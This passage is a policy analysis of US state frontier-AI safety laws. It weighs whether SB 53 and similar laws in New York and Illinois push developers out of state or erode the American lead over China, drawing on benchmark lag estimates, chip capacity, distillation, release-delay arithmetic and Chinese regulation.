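**Withheld releases.** Companies do hold models back, but the American cases have had causes other than state law. Dougherty mentions Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous a cyberweapon to release to the public. The federal government imposed the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

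OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and Crowell & Moring says OpenAI designed it to fit all three states' laws. The framework is the clearest evidence of how a leading developer responded, which was to comply. It shows that complying was better for OpenAI than leaving, but not that complying was inexpensive.

xAI went to court. Besides its suit over Colorado's discrimination law, it challenged a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block that law while the case continued, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to uphold the refusal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Neither is a frontier safety law, but the cases show that a developer with a serious objection to a state law has a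 cheaper option than moving.

Supporters of SB 1047 predicted in 2024 that companies would stay. In CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt*, Sunny Gandhi of the youth advocacy group Encode Justice wrote that threats to leave "ring hollow" because start-ups have a better chance of great success in Silicon Valley than anywhere else in the country. He gave no data, but the reasoning is plausible. Researchers and investors gather where others already are, and a company that leaves gives up being near them. This advantage could still erode slowly as companies open second offices elsewhere and founders start new companies there, even if no famous company announces a move.

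The available evidence could easily miss a change like that. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027. Few companies are large enough to have the main duties, so a single merger or founder's tax bill can change the overall result. The AI boom could also hide a modest loss, since the industry can grow quickly in California and still grow less than it would have without the law.

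If a developer blocked its model in one state while selling it in the state next door, that would be much better evidence that it had left because of a state law than any change of headquarters. Taxes, electricity and mergers could not easily explain the block, and customers would notice it on the first day.

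## Whether state safety laws could cost the United States its lead over China

A developer that stays in California and complies with SB 53 could still lose ground to Chinese competitors if complying slowed it down enough. The delay required depends on the size of the American lead, and 2026 estimates of that lead range from about two to about eight months.

### How far ahead American developers are

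One estimate of the lead, from early December 2026, is about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index of test scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The first closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) to score as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which did so 93 days before 3 December.

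Part of that figure has built up since Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, when the lag was 64 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the lag was 52 days. For competition between countries, the date a company first offers a model matters more than the date it publishes the weights, so 52 days is arguably the fairest figure for this launch. Raschka puts other launches further behind the frontier, with DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95.

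His comparison also leaves out models on both sides. A Chinese company might have a closed model better than Kimi, and American companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

Other tests mostly give a longer lead:

- In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai six to seven months behind the closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
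- Across many kinds of task, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- CAISI, the federal testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind in the spring, using tests that were partly secret. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

The gap between DeepSeek's figure and CAISI's fits a wider pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 benchmarks and found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. A developer can tune its model for a public test, or the questions can leak into its training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide. That suggests Raschka's figure of three months is low. But CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 before either of the recent Kimi models existed, so its figure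 of eight months may be out of date.

The US lead in cybersecurity also varies from one Chinese company to another. CAISI found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 overall, but a newer one, from February 2026, on cyber tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the best recent models on cyber tasks in a joint test.

These figures allow a rough check on SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Epoch AI had put the average gap at around three months in October 2025, and its average for the first months under the law was four. If the law had badly slowed American developers, the gap would probably have shrunk. The general figures therefore show no sign of the damage that opponents predicted. They don't show that SB 53 helped either, because the change is small enough to be noise and the cyber gap narrowed over roughly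 the same period.

### Chips and computing capacity

The American advantage in computing is much larger than the lead in models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. US export controls keep the best American chips out of China and hold back Chinese chipmakers. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

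Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips it probably contained. They concluded that the campus had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

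China has plenty of buildings and electricity, but its chips limit its AI capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China against 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than the one in AI chips. Huawei's 910C, the main chip at the Horinger campus, has about three quarters of the computing power of an H100, while Nvidia's B300 has two and a half times that of an H100. If Huawei could replace each 910C with a B300 and find the electricity to run them, the campus would have more than three times its present computing capacity.

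The United States' sevenfold advantage in chips has produced a lead of only a few months, partly because a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. If each H100-equivalent at the Horinger campus sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, the campus could reach the state laws' compute threshold of 10^26 operations in about 36 days. Colossus 2 could do it in under three days. A Chinese company can therefore train a frontier model despite the chip shortage, but the shortage limits how many experiments it can run beforehand and how many customers it can serve afterwards.

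Unlike state frontier laws, federal decisions affect the supply of chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rules restrict sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and require licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Someone whose main worry is the American lead should care much more about chip controls than about SB 53, though they can favour tight controls and oppose the law as well.

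### Training on American models' outputs

Chinese developers partly make up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training their own models on answers from stronger American models. A developer pays for each expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. Distillation is legal in itself, and developers elsewhere do it too, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

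How much of China's progress comes from distillation is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, The Decoder reports. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own architecture, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*

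佘 adds that Moonshot improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and treats this as a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models' abilities come entirely from distillation. It does count against that extreme claim, but distillation may still have been important, since Moonshot could have kept using answers collected earlier or found ways around the defences.

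The more Chinese companies rely on their own methods, the more an American delay would reduce the US lead, because a delay also slows any rival that learns from American models. Most Chinese companies presumably both develop their own methods and learn from American models, and the Shanghai researchers warned that heavy use of distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

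### What a two-week delay would do

The case least favourable to the state laws is one in which Chinese companies advance entirely by their own methods. If the American lead is 13 weeks and a law delays every American release by two weeks, the lead on the first model falls to 11 weeks, a loss of about 15 percent. The second model also comes out two weeks later than it would have without the law, so the lead on that model is also 11 weeks and the loss does not grow.

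The loss would compound if researchers stopped work during each delay. Suppose a model takes eight weeks to build, and the team starts the next one only after releasing the last. Each model then takes ten weeks instead of eight, and falls another two weeks behind the original schedule:

| Model | Lead in weeks if research continues | Lead in weeks if research stops during each delay |
|---|---|---|
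| First | 11 | 11 |
| Second | 11 | 9 |
| Third | 11 | 7 |
| Sixth | 11 | 1 |
| Seventh | 11 | China is one week ahead |

The seventh model would come out in week 70, so the short lead would be gone in about 16 months. This is the outcome opponents of the laws fear.

But compliance is more likely to slow research than to stop it. Writing a report or answering lawyers' questions occupies some people for some of the time, and a large laboratory can start its next training run meanwhile. If compliance made research 1 percent slower, a 13-week lead would last about 25 years.

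A company's researchers can also use a finished model before the public gets it. This matters most for people who hold the dominance doctrine, because they expect the decisive advantage to come from AI systems that speed up research inside the company. SB 53 does not require a company to get permission for this internal use. If a release were delayed, the company would still lose some sales and user feedback, and the lost revenue could eventually mean fewer chips. But it would be selling its previous model in the meantime, so it would lose only part of its income.

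Distillation would reduce the effect further. If half of Chinese progress depended on American releases, a two-week delay would also set the Chinese companies back by about a week, and the lead would fall to 12 weeks instead of 11.

### Which duties could hold up a release

None of the three enacted state laws requires a developer to wait two weeks, or any fixed period. Their main duties differ a good deal in whether they could affect a release date at all:

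| Duty | States | Could it hold up a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | All three | Yes, if the company has promised tests that it has not finished |
| Publish a report on each new model | All three | Briefly, if the report or the risk assessment behind it is not ready |
| Report serious incidents | All three | No, the deadline runs from the incident |
| File an ownership or disclosure statement | New York and Illinois | Only if the company has failed to file |
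| Hire an outside auditor | Illinois, from 2028 | No, the audit is yearly and separate from releases |

The safety framework is the most likely source of a real delay. For example, a company might promise in its framework to spend four weeks testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. If a competitor then launches a strong model, the company may want to cut the tests to two weeks and release its own model sooner. Without a state law, it could do so and accept some criticism. Under SB 53, cutting the tests would be illegal, so complying would delay the release by two weeks.

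Opponents could fairly say that this delay would come when competition was fiercest. Supporters want the delay because a promise to test is worth little if a company drops it whenever a competitor launches something. The company could still revise its framework first, and a company that had never promised the tests would not be delayed.

A requirement to wait for an official's approval would be different, because the company could not control how long the wait lasted or avoid it by promising less. No state has such a requirement, but the federal government has come closer. The Commerce Department's action in June kept Anthropic's two best models off the market for 19 days, about a fifth of a 13-week lead. The 30-day federal review that the White House asked for equals about a third of that lead, and a provisional emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, or about half of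 it.

SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" had no time limit. A company whose lawyers spent three months deciding whether a risk was reasonable could have lost the whole 13 weeks on that model. The foreign-rival argument was therefore much more plausible against SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act than it is against the laws that states enacted. However, opponents never showed that such long delays were likely.

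### The rules Chinese developers face at home

Since 2023, China has required security assessments for public AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a company must also register its model and show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects people's rights and is reasonably reliable. A national standard from April 2025, which is formally a recommendation, gives concrete criteria for these assessments across 31 categories of risk.

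China regulates catastrophic risk more lightly. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control but is not binding. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to assess safety before releasing models and to keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer would have to publish at least a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

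So a Chinese company may have to wait for officials before it releases a model. The state laws impose no such wait on American companies, but they do require them to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, which China does not require of its companies. The Chinese rules delay releases more. Baidu waited about six months in 2023, and even the few weeks that later models needed would be comparable to the two-week delay in the example above.

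This comparison has limits. The 2023 rules cover only public-facing services, so Chinese researchers can also keep working while the company waits for an assessment. A government that wants its companies to succeed can speed up that assessment, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Beijing is helping its developers in other ways. AsiaOne reports that official documents encourage distillation as a cheap way to spread AI through manufacturing, though they do not tell companies to use American models.

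Still, Chinese developers are regulated too. Their models already need an assessment before release, and more rules may follow, because Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic risks. If regulators agreed, Chinese companies would have the same paperwork that American companies have under state law, in addition to the assessment.

### Theft and foreign open-weight models

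Supporters of the laws also cite national security, arguing that safety duties can protect the US lead by making models harder to steal. Rendall and colleagues mention that some analysts think espionage could make any country's advantage short-lived. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how the company secures the weights of unreleased models, and the company must follow the framework after publishing it.

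This benefit can be weighed against the delay a law might cause. If a Chinese company stole a model's weights on the day of release, the 13-week lead on that model would disappear. A law that delayed each model by two weeks would remove two thirteenths of the lead, so it would have to reduce the chance of theft by about 15 percentage points per model to make up for the delay, counting only the effect on the lead. That is a large reduction to expect from requiring companies to describe their security practices and follow them, particularly as they already have strong reasons to guard their weights. A law that delayed each model by one day would have to reduce the chance by only about one percentage point, which is much more plausible.

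SB 53 is weaker on theft than supporters might like, because a company has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. New York copied that limit. If a foreign government stole a model and used it for its own research, the company would not have to tell either state. Security rules for weights also do nothing to stop distillation, since a distiller collects the model's answers by asking it questions like any other customer.

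Opponents have a good point that state safety laws will struggle to reach Chinese open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models it was compared with. If a Chinese model with weak safeguards matches an American one a few months later, an American safety law reduces some kinds of misuse for only those few months.

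Those months are valuable because people can use them to fix vulnerable software, but that is also a reason to worry about delay. If defenders would have used the new American model to find the flaws, releasing it two weeks later gives them two fewer weeks before attackers have something similar. A developer could avoid most of this loss by giving trusted defenders early access, which none of the three state laws forbids. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

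### A narrow lead and later laws

The case for worrying about small delays became stronger in 2026. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers and companies had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, and that this lead might have collapsed. A two-week delay would be about 8 percent of a six-month lead, but 27 percent of the 52 days that separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from Claude Fable 5.1. An opponent who believes the shorter estimates has more reason to object to any given delay than one who trusts CAISI's estimate of eight months.

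However, a lead this short can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to state laws. Between 23 October and 3 December, the lag behind the frontier on Raschka's index grew from 52 days to 93 because Moonshot had not yet released anything better. A two-week delay from a state law would be hard to notice among changes of that size. It would still be a real loss, since a persistent delay shortens the lead even when the figures are noisy, but it is difficult to call it decisive unless one thinks that the race will end at a particular moment and that two weeks will determine who wins.

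Opponents can also argue that today's laws matter less than the ones that follow. A state that asks for documents now may later want to approve them. If a future law required a 30-day approval for every model, it would use up a third of a 13-week lead. If it also made companies pause training, the loss could compound as in the example. Anyone who cares about the lead would have good reason to oppose such a law, and could do so without opposing SB 53.

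It is harder to say whether disclosure laws make approval laws more likely. California and New York have so far gone the other way, since both gave up a proposed ban on releasing dangerous models before enacting a frontier law. A serious accident could reverse that, but frightened legislators might pass a strict law whether or not they already had a mild one. They would probably write a worse law without company reports to work from.
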